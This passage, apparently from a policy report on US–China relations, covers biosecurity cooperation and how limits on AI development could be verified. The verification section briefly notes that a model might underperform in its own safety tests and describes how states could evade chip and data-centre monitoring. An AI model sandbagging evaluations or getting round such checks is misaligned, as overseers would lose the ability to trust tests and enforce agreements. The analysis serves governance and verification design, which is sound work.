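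The accidents are unlikely to have started the talks, but they probably helped turn a planned conversation about misuse into an agreement about warnings. Even that would be doubtful if American or Chinese officials had proposed warnings about their own models before 16 July, when Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

The danger of AI attacks can also worsen the rivalry, because Bessent treats it as a reason for American laboratories to stay ahead. After Shenzhen, Trump announced "joint guardrails" and said he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules, but he also repeated his slogan about winning.

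The claim that shared accidents create cooperation has not yet had its most important test, because no AI agent from either country is known to have accidentally caused serious damage in the other. If one did, and the responsible government gave a warning before the victim had traced the agent, the claim would have much better support. If that government instead denied responsibility and the other responded with sanctions, the accident would have driven the two countries further apart.

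## Whether synthetic biology gives them a stronger common interest

Infectious disease gives the United States and China a simpler reason to cooperate than AI does. A government that deliberately released a contagious pathogen would endanger its own people too, whereas an attacker can aim software at one country's hospitals. Biology therefore seems a natural place for the two governments to start, even if they agree on little else.

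However, the threat to each country differs somewhat. A state could vaccinate its soldiers before an attack, or choose a disease that ruins a rival's harvest. In *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, Khotcholava (2026) argues that protective measures must cover agriculture and military equipment as well as the risks that AI adds. Biology is also a large industry that both countries want to lead. And the two governments have blamed each other for Covid-19, which killed more than a million Americans and a disputed number of Chinese people.

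### What AI adds

AI could coach people with little training through laboratory work, or it could help trained biologists do things they previously could not. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of the first kind of help. In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience access to a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. About half, chosen at random, could use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, while the rest had only the internet. Nobody taught the participants any methods. Together, their tasks resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the trial used a harmless virus from gene therapy. The core steps were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

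| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among those who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

On the main measure the groups differed by one person, which chance could easily explain. The AI group did better at growing cells, but across all participants the difference just missed the usual standard of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that AI lowered the success rate.

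So few people finished the core sequence that the trial could have missed a large effect. The researchers calculated that if AI had tripled the odds of finishing, raising the completion rate from about 7 to about 17 per cent, a trial of this size would have failed to detect the effect about a quarter of the time. If AI had only doubled the odds, the trial would have missed the effect nearly two-thirds of the time.

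The trial also used models from mid-2025, which developers have since replaced, though the researchers had them without the filters that block dangerous answers. No published trial has yet repeated the experiment with 2026 models. Better models might help more, depending on why the novices failed, because a better model can correct wrong advice more easily than it can make up for a lack of hands-on skill. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because they needed to see a technique and not just read about it. But an analysis of the AI group's transcripts by SecureBio and RAND, listed in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, found that the models often gave wrong advice.

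Developers' own tests of newer models suggest more reason to worry about skilled users. In its June 2026 system card (a report on how a model was tested) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It still judged the model to be below its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic was assessing its own product. Its finding does not contradict the trial, because it concerns groups that could hire experts.

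AI has sped up the work of trained researchers while doing little for novices. Hong and colleagues suggest that one reason is that experts can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. King and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2026 that AI models had designed complete viruses, 16 of which worked. The viruses infect bacteria, not people, and could help to treat infections that resist other treatments. In a commentary quoted by Homeland Security Newswire, Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke write that AI can now compose viral genomes but that the governance to steer it safely does not exist.

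If AI mostly helps novices, the new danger comes largely from terrorists and criminals, whom both governments want to stop. If it mostly helps experts, it also strengthens government laboratories, and each country has to wonder what the other's laboratories are doing. Experts can be criminals too. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army laboratory sent the anthrax letters of 2001. But the evidence so far suggests that AI helps experts more, which makes the common interest weaker than people often assume when they picture a terrorist using a chatbot.

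### Mirror life

Many biological molecules have a left-handed and a right-handed form, which are mirror images of each other, like a pair of hands (Field 2024, *Scientists urge halt to research on creating synthetic "mirror" bacteria*). A mirror bacterium would consist of the opposite forms of the molecules that natural life uses. Nobody has made one. In December 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues 2024) called for a wide discussion of the danger. Two of the paper's 38 authors write in Think Global Health that mirror bacteria could resist many of the body's immune defences, and that scientists might be able to build them within 10 to 30 years. According to BBC Science Focus, antibiotics and the natural enemies of bacteria might not stop them either, so they could spread through crops and wildlife as well as people.

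The Chinese researchers Chenli Liu (Shenzhen), Weiwen Zhang (Tianjin) and Xinguang Zhu (Shanghai) helped to write the warning about mirror life. The European Union, the United States and China had all funded mirror-life projects, some as recently as 2019. Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* reports that Kate Adamala had herself worked towards mirror cells. Her decision to give up that work is more convincing than a minister's endorsement of a principle.

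Mirror life should be an easy case for governments as well. Nuclear weapons gave their owners a strategic advantage, but mirror bacteria seem to offer few benefits (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), so a country has little reason to break a promise not to make them. Governments also have time to write rules, and no industry would lose money from them.

Mirror life has prompted statements but few rules, and the United States and China have announced no joint rule. Participants in the Spirit of Asilomar, a 2025 biotechnology conference, agreed that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Britain's public research funder added mirror biology to its guidance on research with a risk of misuse. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* quotes Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a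 British biosecurity expert, who was disappointed that there had been no immediate moratorium.

The hard part is deciding which research to limit. WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) warns that some enabling technologies, such as mirror genomes, could be key steps towards a mirror organism. Research on mirror molecules also has peaceful uses, such as drugs that the body breaks down slowly. The newsletter SNS's *How Close Is Mirror Life Really?* (2026) describes Ting Zhu, of Westlake University in Hangzhou, as the only leading researcher who did not sign a joint call for a moratorium. That does not mean he plans to make a mirror bacterium. But a limit on the useful earlier steps could close off a field in which Chinese laboratories are strong, and Beijing might then see the limit as another attempt to hold China back.

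Governments have built on scientists' caution before. Influenza researchers once voluntarily paused experiments that could make a virus more transmissible, and the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* notes that US policies on such research came afterwards. Those policies were national, but mirror life would need an international rule.

### Screening orders for DNA

Laboratories often order DNA online. Suppliers that screen orders compare each one with a list of sequences of concern, which are linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins, and check that the customer has a legitimate use for the DNA. If something looks wrong, they investigate before shipping. In ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, US health officials recommend similar checks for makers of benchtop synthesisers, machines that print DNA inside a laboratory.

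*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the screening of nucleic acid orders to 2002, when researchers made poliovirus chemically. Companies began screening voluntarily over the following years. In April 2024 a Biden administration framework made screening a condition of federal research funding, but in May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. The replacement appeared on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

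Under the new US policy, anyone who receives federal money for the life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and benchtop DNA synthesisers from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that these suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of DNA, using software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. The suppliers also have to check their customers, alert the authorities to suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop synthesisers must block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

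The policy doesn't cover private buyers, so a supplier that sells only to them has little reason to pay for screening. Bills in both houses of Congress would close this gap, and they have unusually broad support. According to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter for mandatory screening in June 2026, along with leaders of companies that make DNA. In China, 王's *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (2026) reported American biologists' reactions to the new policy. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would have enough money for the work. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy applies only in the United States and leaves out the many benchtop machines that laboratories already own.

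China's Biosecurity Law, in force since 2021, requires buyers of equipment and biological agents on a control list to register them, and bars individuals from owning them. The law does not itself require DNA companies to screen what they sell, and China appears to have no counterpart to the American system of certified suppliers. Some companies with large operations in China screen anyway. GenScript, which has major facilities in Nanjing, belongs to an international industry group whose members agree to screen orders and customers.

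Each country's safety depends partly on the other's DNA suppliers, because a criminal turned away by an American company could try a Chinese one, or the reverse. Cooperation would also give away little, since learning to recognise dangerous orders doesn't make a Chinese company better at making drugs. The two governments could accept each other's certificates, or have their experts test suppliers in both countries with fake orders.

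*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) proposes that by 2030 more than 80 per cent of suppliers should screen orders and customers, and that 90 per cent should correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. If the second target applied only to companies that screen, about 72 per cent of all suppliers would catch a dangerous order. A buyer who knew which companies made up the other 28 per cent could order from them undetected, so the test results would have to stay confidential. Monrad and colleagues also want policies that leave such buyers unsure whether they would be caught.

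American screening standards could spread to China without any agreement. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign companies may adopt them to keep access to the American market. A Chinese supplier that wanted to sell to an American university would have a commercial reason to meet NIST's standards. But this incentive lasts only while Washington lets Chinese companies sell in the United States, and Washington is increasingly trying to keep some of them out.

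### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, whose members include the United States and China, has banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons since 1975. Prior (2026), in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*, notes that the convention binds 189 countries but has no independent inspection body. Members exchange annual declarations, but nobody checks them on site.

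The Soviet Union helped to create the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly broke it. Its weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in an organisation called Biopreparat that posed as civilian. After the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk in 1979 killed at least 66 people, Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility only in 1992. Soviet citizens were as vulnerable to disease as anyone, but the programme continued even after it had killed some of them. Many Soviet officials assumed that the United States was cheating too, and in a trust dilemma that belief is enough to make both sides less safe.

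Negotiators spent years on a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention that would have added declarations, visits and investigations. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and could expose military and commercial secrets. China has long called for legally binding verification. The United States has therefore been the bigger obstacle to verification, although China risks little by supporting inspections while another country blocks them.

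On 23 September 2025 Trump seemed to reverse the American position when he told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention "by pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, urged other members to use the political opening instead of analysing the details. Trump had given few details. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* calculates that he spent less than two minutes of his 58-minute speech on the subject, and the White House published no plan.

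American officials explained the idea in Geneva on 15 December, at a lunchtime event alongside the members' annual meeting. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, listed ways AI could help countries fill in their declarations, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and detect outbreaks. His last paragraph, on verification, called for "new thinking" but did not mention AI. The United States submitted no working paper. The annual meeting ended after one day because Russia blocked its agenda.

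AI might still help inspectors one day, for example by comparing declarations with published research and trade records. But a member state that distrusts the United States would also distrust an AI system that the United States had trained, and software cannot examine a laboratory that the host government keeps closed.

The wider negotiations have gone better than Trump's proposal. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that by 21 August members had agreed, or nearly agreed, on 93.5 per cent of a draft text. The draft would create two permanent mechanisms, one to review science and technology and one to help countries use biology peacefully. Members had also settled most of the list of topics for later talks on verification. The percentage doesn't measure how hard the remaining text will be to settle, and any member can block it. Leonardo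 Bencini, Italy's ambassador, warned that the whole process could implode if the last session, due in December 2026, ended without agreement.

Even complete success would lead only to more talks about inspections. A separate treaty on AI and biological weapons looks even less likely, and *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (Lewis, 2026) dismisses calls for one as disconnected from reality. But US–China rivalry does not explain most of the recent trouble in Geneva. Russia stopped the 2025 meeting, and in August 2026 Iran and the United States together asked for more time on one proposal.

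### Competition over drugs, data and blame

In April 2025 the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, created by Congress, warned that China was quickly moving towards dominance in biotechnology. It said the United States had about three years to respond and called for at least $15 billion of public money over five years. The commission's final report also included DNA screening, as the campaign group ARI (2026) points out. Some of the officials most worried about China therefore want a safeguard that would protect China too.

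Since then, Washington has mostly tried to reduce its dependence on China. The BIOSECURE Act, which became law in December 2025, restricts federal purchases from "biotechnology companies of concern" and federal contracts that rely on their products. Officials are due to publish the first list of these companies by 18 December 2026. In June, the Pentagon added WuXi AppTec, a large contract researcher and manufacturer, to its separate list of Chinese military companies, but a court order in August forced it to remove the company. Legal 500's *The Double Helix Bind* (2026) says American drug companies rely too heavily on Chinese research and manufacturing to stop using them quickly.

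The Treasury proposed in October to ban many American investments in Chinese biotechnology. Its list of prohibited technologies includes dangerous agents and toxins, but also vaccines, DNA sequencing and laboratory automation, according to National Law Review's *Treasury Proposes to Include Biotechnology as Prohibited Technology under COINS Act*. A ban this broad could stop an American investor from backing a Chinese vaccine that would help both countries in a pandemic.

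Research ties have also weakened. In April 2025 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) cut off Chinese institutions from its restricted databases of human genetic and health information. China already required foreign researchers to work through Chinese partners and get approval to use the country's genetic material. In July 2026 the White House limited federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that could make a pathogen more harmful, and for "international research of concern" (Jones Day, 2026). In Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), NIH director Jay Bhattacharya counts foreign research without proper oversight among the things too risky to pursue.

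These limits may prevent some accidents. But a laboratory in Wuhan that loses American money can continue with Chinese money, and American officials can then no longer demand reports from it as a condition of the grant. A joint rule on the most dangerous experiments would do more, but the two governments would have to discuss each other's laboratories, which the dispute over Covid-19 has made very difficult.

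In the UN speech in which he proposed AI verification, Trump blamed the pandemic on "reckless experiments overseas". A Chinese government paper of April 2025 suggested that the virus might have appeared in the United States first. Two months later, an expert group advising the World Health Organization (WHO) found that the available evidence favoured a natural origin but could not rule out a laboratory leak. China had not supplied hundreds of early genetic sequences that the WHO had asked for, or enough information about work at laboratories in Wuhan. Neither government now has much incentive to be open about the next outbreak. If Chinese officials found a leak, they would expect Washington to use an admission against them for years, but hiding it would delay both countries' response.

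### Whether the common interest has prevailed

So far, synthetic biology has not given the two governments a stronger common interest. In 2026 they agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel for AI, where their interests supposedly conflict more, but they have announced nothing similar for biology. This may be because biology already has international institutions. WHO members must report a possible international health emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. But the United States left the WHO in January 2026, which weakened this way for the two countries to warn each other, even as they build a new one for AI.

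Washington also has fewer people working on biosecurity than it did. UNN's *The Trump administration fears that AI could facilitate the creation of biological* (2026), citing the Washington Post, reports that the White House had about 30 biosecurity specialists at the end of Biden's term and now relies on a small group that includes a part-time RAND employee and an Air Force doctor. OpenAI has briefed the White House and about six agencies on biological threats, which suggests officials take the danger seriously. But a joint system for DNA screening would need permanent staff who could work with Chinese counterparts over many years.

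The common interest has had more effect among scientists, who wrote the mirror-life warning together, and within each country. The American screening policy makes sense regardless of China, and it will also make Chinese people slightly safer. Such measures do not require trust, so they can continue when relations are bad. However, they leave gaps where one country's precautions depend on the other's, above all in DNA supply and early warning of outbreaks.

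A promise by the United States and China not to fund the creation of mirror bacteria would be welcome, but it would be weak evidence about the wider relationship, since neither country wants them much. Mutual recognition of DNA screening would be better evidence, because Washington would have to let approved Chinese suppliers keep selling to American laboratories. The BIOSECURE list will give an early indication. A short list of companies with clear military ties would keep such an arrangement possible, while a long one that included suppliers with good screening would remove those suppliers' main reason to adopt American standards. The most convincing evidence would come from an outbreak in either country, if its government shared the first genetic sequences and laboratory records within days and the other did not respond with sanctions.

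## Whether restraint could be checked in time

A promise to limit AI development would protect a rival only if the rival could discover a violation early enough to respond. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assume that the violator is a powerful state that holds the chips itself and will spend billions of dollars to evade inspectors. They want checks that would make a banned training run take more than 100 times as long. Most of the methods they describe still need years of development, although inspectors with enough access could make up for much of the missing technology.

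The RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that developers use their declared chips as they claim, and that nobody is using undeclared ones.

### Counting chips and checking their work

Counting chips requires no new technology. Each country would declare its AI data centres and list the chips in them. Inspectors would check the chips' identifying numbers, install cameras and watch the exits so that nobody could remove chips unnoticed. New chips are easier to track than old ones because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips. However, inspection visits take a lot of labour and do not provide continuous monitoring. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates these visits as usable now, but cites a judgement that the strictest audits, designed to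 detect active deception, are "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

Timed signals could also help to prove where a chip is. Servers in known places would send the chip a signal and time its reply. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server, because no signal travels faster than light. The chip would sign its replies with a secret digital key, but a state that extracted the key could have another computer answer in the chip's place. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes this method as new but not invasive, and on-site inspection as established but invasive. Washington could test both on exported chips before an international agreement had to rely on them.

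Finding out what the chips are doing is harder, because training a model and running one both consist of basic arithmetic. A data centre could keep a log of its work, and inspectors could re-run samples in another data centre that both countries trust. The inspectors would then subtract the confirmed work from everything the chips could have done in that time. The remainder would have to be too small for a banned training run.

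Under a strict limit, an operator would have to account for nearly all of its chips' time. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues sets an upper limit of 10^24 FLOP, which would take 1,600 H100 chips one week at the rate they assume. A data centre with 10,000 such chips has 520,000 chip-weeks in a year, so its operator would have to account for 99.7 per cent of them. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP, about 69 per cent would be enough. Chips often repeat calculations to save memory, and Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run declared at 10^25 FLOP that actually used 1.5 times as much. That gap could hide several violations of the stricter limit.

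Another approach is to divide the chips into groups of, say, 128 and allow only slow connections between groups. In large training runs, thousands of chips must constantly exchange data, whereas a chatbot can answer questions with far fewer. Inspectors could check the cables and network equipment without reading any code. But developers are learning to train models over slower connections, and the limits could also block permitted uses such as video. The limits would work better for enforcing a high ceiling on training compute than a low one. At the rate above, a single group of 128 chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in about three months, but would need 24 years to reach 10^26.

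| Method | What it could reveal | How soon it could work |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections, chip registers and cameras | Chips that are missing, moved or added at declared sites | Mostly within a year or two, if governments allow access |
| Location signals | A chip that has left its declared region | Two to four years |
| Re-running logged work | A false account of how a developer used its chips | One to five years |
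| Slow connections between groups of chips | Cables or equipment that would allow a large training run | Within a year |
| Secure monitoring on or beside each chip | What the chip is computing, and which chips it works with | Two to five years |
| Network taps and power meters | Differences between declared and actual work | After more research on the devices and the analysis |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Hidden projects, false records and broken safety promises | Within a year |
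| National intelligence | Any of the above, including undeclared sites | Now, though other countries may not accept the evidence |

Baker and colleagues favour combining methods so that a cheat has to defeat all of them. They describe six layers: security features in chips, network taps, power meters and similar sensors, whistleblowers, interviews, and intelligence. If six independent checks each had a 30 per cent chance of catching a violation, together they would catch it 88 per cent of the time. But some of these layers would probably fail together, because whistleblowing and interviews depend on the same employees, and a government that kept its staff loyal or frightened would weaken both. Those two layers could also start soonest. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around the technical layers until research has made substantial progress.

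### Data centres that nobody declares

None of the checks on declared chips would catch a country that trained its model on undeclared ones. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) consider this the weakest point of any agreement based on computing power, and ask how small a data centre must be for outsiders to be unable to find it.

A site with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of that size in satellite images. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of coolers as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. That is only one study, and intelligence agencies may do better. But a government trying to hide a site might conceal 10,000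 chips or more.

Such sites could quickly break a strict limit. At the same rate as before, 10,000 hidden chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in about a day, and the hundred chips in the container would reach it in 16 weeks. If the limit were 10^26 FLOP, the container would need about 30 years to reach it, but the larger site could do so in 16 weeks.

Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer to follow chips from the factory instead of searching for buildings. This could work well for new chips but comes too late for those already sold. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. An agreement that brought all new chips under control would at least stop the hidden stock from growing.

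### What inspectors might learn

Even a government that intended to comply might refuse inspections. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the openness that proves compliance can also expose a country's weaknesses. An inspector who checks a military base for banned weapons also learns how to attack it. A deal therefore needs enough openness to make cheating risky, but not so much that the other side would gain more by exploiting what it learns than by keeping the deal.

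If Washington would trust a limit only with a 60 per cent chance of catching a violation, but Beijing could safely allow only enough access for a 40 per cent chance, no deal would be possible, even if both preferred one to a race. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed only whether a country was complying, however tempting it was to cheat, because the monitored country could open up until any cheating would be noticed.

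A state can halt its weapons programmes and still appear to be hiding them, as Iraq did. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct the most intrusive inspections. According to Coe and Vaynman, Saddam Hussein's government feared that the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow it. Washington took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons, which contributed to the 2003 war.

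AI developers have equally sensitive secrets. Scher and Thiergart compare the code and weights of a future frontier model to the location of a country's nuclear weapons. Even a list of data centres could be dangerous if the two countries threaten to sabotage each other's projects, as Hendrycks and colleagues propose. Moving chips into a few large sites would make them easier to count but also easier to attack.

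Engineers reply that the trusted data centre that re-runs a developer's work could be limited to reporting whether the log was accurate. Inspectors could live at the site and have little contact with their own government. The two countries could also build an AI system together that reads the secret code and reports a single result. All these methods depend on something or someone that both sides trust. Beijing already worries that American H200 chips contain hidden vulnerabilities, so it would be unlikely to accept a monitoring device from an American company without taking it apart.

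*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to avoid part of this problem. The equipment would record what passes between a data centre and the outside world, without needing a processor that both sides trust. Inspectors would still need a way to determine from the recording whether the developer had kept to the rules, ideally without learning what the developer was building.

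A simpler protection is to keep AI data centres away from other secrets. Scher and Thiergart advise countries not to build them on military bases or mix AI chips with other computers. Inspectors could then count chips without seeing anything else of military value, but the models would still need protection.

### Training runs, agents and laboratories

Coe and Vaynman expect limits to be hardest to check when the banned item is small, quick to make, spread over many sites or similar to something civilian. By this standard, limits on large training runs should be fairly easy to check. The runs need thousands of scarce chips for weeks or months, and most of the data centres belong to companies.

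Rules on what AI agents may do are harder to check. Inspectors would need to know about every running copy of a model, and running a copy takes far fewer chips than training the model did. Scher and Thiergart think the most promising method is to keep a model inside a few closely guarded data centres and monitor those. This cannot work for an open-weight model, and would be impractical for a drone that has to operate without a connection. The Shenzhen understanding on human involvement in military decisions concerns this kind of use, so even a written version would be difficult to verify.

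Inspectors could compare digital fingerprints to confirm that a deployed model is the same one that passed its safety tests. But a developer could have made the model underperform in those tests, or the model might have done so by itself. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests using software to examine users' prompts, the model's answers and its use of tools for signs of banned research. Few companies or ministries would want a foreign government involved in that monitoring.

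Biological work has no equivalent of the AI chip. A vaccine maker and a weapons programme can use the same equipment, and a small sample can grow into a large one. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general dilemma that states want to restrict a technology's military uses without losing its civilian benefits. Iraq concealed most of its biological weapons programme for years after the Gulf War of 1991. According to Coe and Vaynman, outsiders discovered the hidden parts only after a family dispute led Saddam's son-in-law to defect. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, so it depends heavily on such chance discoveries.

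DNA screening is the closest equivalent to chip tracking because it checks a supply that many laboratories need, but it would not catch a state that made its own DNA. Discovering a violation in time would help less than it does with AI. A country can respond to a rival's secret training run by resuming its own, but it cannot protect its people from a pathogen by making another one. It would need vaccines, treatments and protective equipment, which may take longer to produce than the weapon.

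### How long a pause could hold

Even good inspectors might become too slow during a long pause in AI development. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a preprint from November, models this problem mathematically. Its inputs are assumptions about an imagined scenario, not measurements of the United States and China.

Gan starts with a follower six months behind the leader. The follower advances through its own research and by copying the leader. In a simplified version, suppose the gap is 100 points and the follower gains about 17 points a month, about 13 from copying and the rest from its own research. At that speed it would catch a leader that had stopped in six months, but there is less to copy as the gap closes. With 50 points left, the follower gains only about 10 a month, and catching up takes 12 months in total.

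If δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month, and u is the initial ratio of copying to the follower's own research, catch-up takes ln(1 + u)/δ months. With δ at 0.133 and u at 3.9, that is 12 months. Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up from the AI Futures Project and worked backwards to estimate that about 80 per cent of the follower's progress comes from copying.

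If both countries paused but kept adding chips, the leader would have less time to respond to a secret restart by the follower. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research speed grows with its square root. After 24 months, each country would have 16 times as much computing power and could do its own research four times as fast. If the follower then secretly resumed work, it would catch the paused leader in 5.74 months instead of 12, even though the gap in capability had not changed since the pause began.

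The less time a country has to respond to cheating, the better inspectors must be at detecting it. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that advances secretly gets 3.2 if its rival does not respond in time, and the rival gets 0.6. If the rival finds out in time, it restarts its own programme and both get 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of timely discovery reaches about 32 per cent, because the cheater's expected payoff is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as if both pause.

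If inspectors take M months on average to find a violation, their chance of finding it within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−w/M). That chance is at least 32 per cent if M is no more than about 2.6 times w. With a 12-month window, inspectors could take 31 months on average and still deter a rational cheat.

Faster inspection costs more. In Gan's example, each country pays 27/M for inspectors who take M months on average, and gains 1.5 from a mutual pause compared with a race. Neither country will therefore pay for inspectors who take less than 18 months on average. Inspectors who take 18 months deter cheating only if the window is at least 6.89 months.

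| Month of the pause | Response window | Slowest average discovery that deters cheating | Payoff after paying for inspection (a race gives 1.00) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 31.3 months | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 26.8 months | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 22.5 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 18.5 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 15.0 months | 0.70 |

The window reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9. From then on, both countries would rather race than pay for enough inspection, even if neither has cheated.

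Deterrence in this model is also weaker than it may sound. At the minimum level of inspection, a country that cheated would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. Even at the start of the pause, the most inspection that both countries would accept gives only a 49 per cent chance of catching a breakout in time, so a government that insisted on 90 per cent would never sign.

Several changes would move the date. Gan estimates that the risk of disaster during the pause would fall by about a third if the two countries also verifiably did the same safety research. Cooperation would then be worth 2.6 instead of 2.5, so each country would be less tempted to cheat and willing to pay more for inspection. A window of 5.44 months would be enough, and the agreement could last until month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend it to month 31.8. The calculation stops there because too little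 of the 36-month pause in Gan's example would remain for a cheat to catch up. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries would need a window of 13.79 months, more than they would have even on the first day.

If a country needed two months to restart its programme after a warning, the agreement would last only until month 10.9. The result would be the same if computing power doubled every three months instead of every six.

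### Why equal rivals are harder to hold

A follower that relies on copying slows down as it approaches the leader, but one with plenty of its own chips does not. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. At the original cost of monitoring, an agreement with such a follower could never start. Halving that cost would lower the required window to 3.45 months, enough for an agreement to start, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months.

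If the two countries are also equal in capability, a secret advance immediately puts the cheating country ahead. The other country has time to respond only if a small lead is not decisive. If a breakout became decisive after the equivalent of 12 months of full-speed progress, the agreement could last until month 12.4. If six months of such progress were enough, the agreement could not start.

The main example is a poor match for China because its follower does only as much research of its own as 1.7 per cent of the leader's computing power would support. By the UN panel's figures, China has about a fifth as much computing power as the United States. The nearest case in Gan's paper corresponds to about 18 per cent. In that case, the follower would catch up in 7.6 months, and the agreement would last until month 2.5.

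These dates are not forecasts. Gan says no evidence guides the values the governments place on survival and control, and small changes in them can shift the dates. If the leader expected to win 60 per cent of the control in a race instead of half, the follower would gain less from cooperating, and the agreement would end at month 2.9. The payoffs also assume milder risks than the AI Futures scenario from which Gan takes other inputs. With that scenario's risks, restarting a race would at first be so dangerous that the leader could not credibly threaten it. An agreement could hold only from month 6.1, after some safety research, to month 10.4.

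The model also assumes that a temporary lead is valuable in itself. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts after 36 months and still reaches the most advanced stage first. If only that final stage mattered, the follower's breakout would not be decisive. The leader could respond much later, though it would also have more reason to cheat, which would worry the follower.

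Gan counts the money and effort that monitoring takes but not the secrets it may expose. Coe and Vaynman treat spending on inspections as negligible and the exposure of secrets as the main obstacle. If inspections cost money and also expose secrets, the countries would accept fewer of them, and an agreement would end sooner than Gan calculates.

### Five years in Plan A

The pause in Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario, would last 60 months. Gan's main example lasts less than a third as long, and the version with cheaper monitoring lasts slightly more than half as long. Plan A's common ceiling would also make the rivals equal, which is the harder case.

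But the two governments would jointly control new chips, so they could stop adding any, an option Gan's example leaves out. In Gan's model, catch-up time shrinks only because research capacity keeps growing, so a freeze on computing power would keep the window open. Better training methods could still close it. At the yearly rate Scher and colleagues give, these improvements would have about the same effect as doubling computing power every seven and a half months, almost as fast as Gan assumes. A long pause would therefore need something like Scher and colleagues' research ban, which is much harder to check than a limit on chips.

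Governments could replace some of Gan's assumptions with measurements. Researchers report that Chinese models lag the leading models by four to eight months, but the leading models keep improving, so this does not show how long it would take to catch up if they stopped. Governments could get better evidence by tracking how quickly developers match a particular model, and comparing those who can copy its answers with those who cannot. A shared chip register would show how fast computing power was growing.

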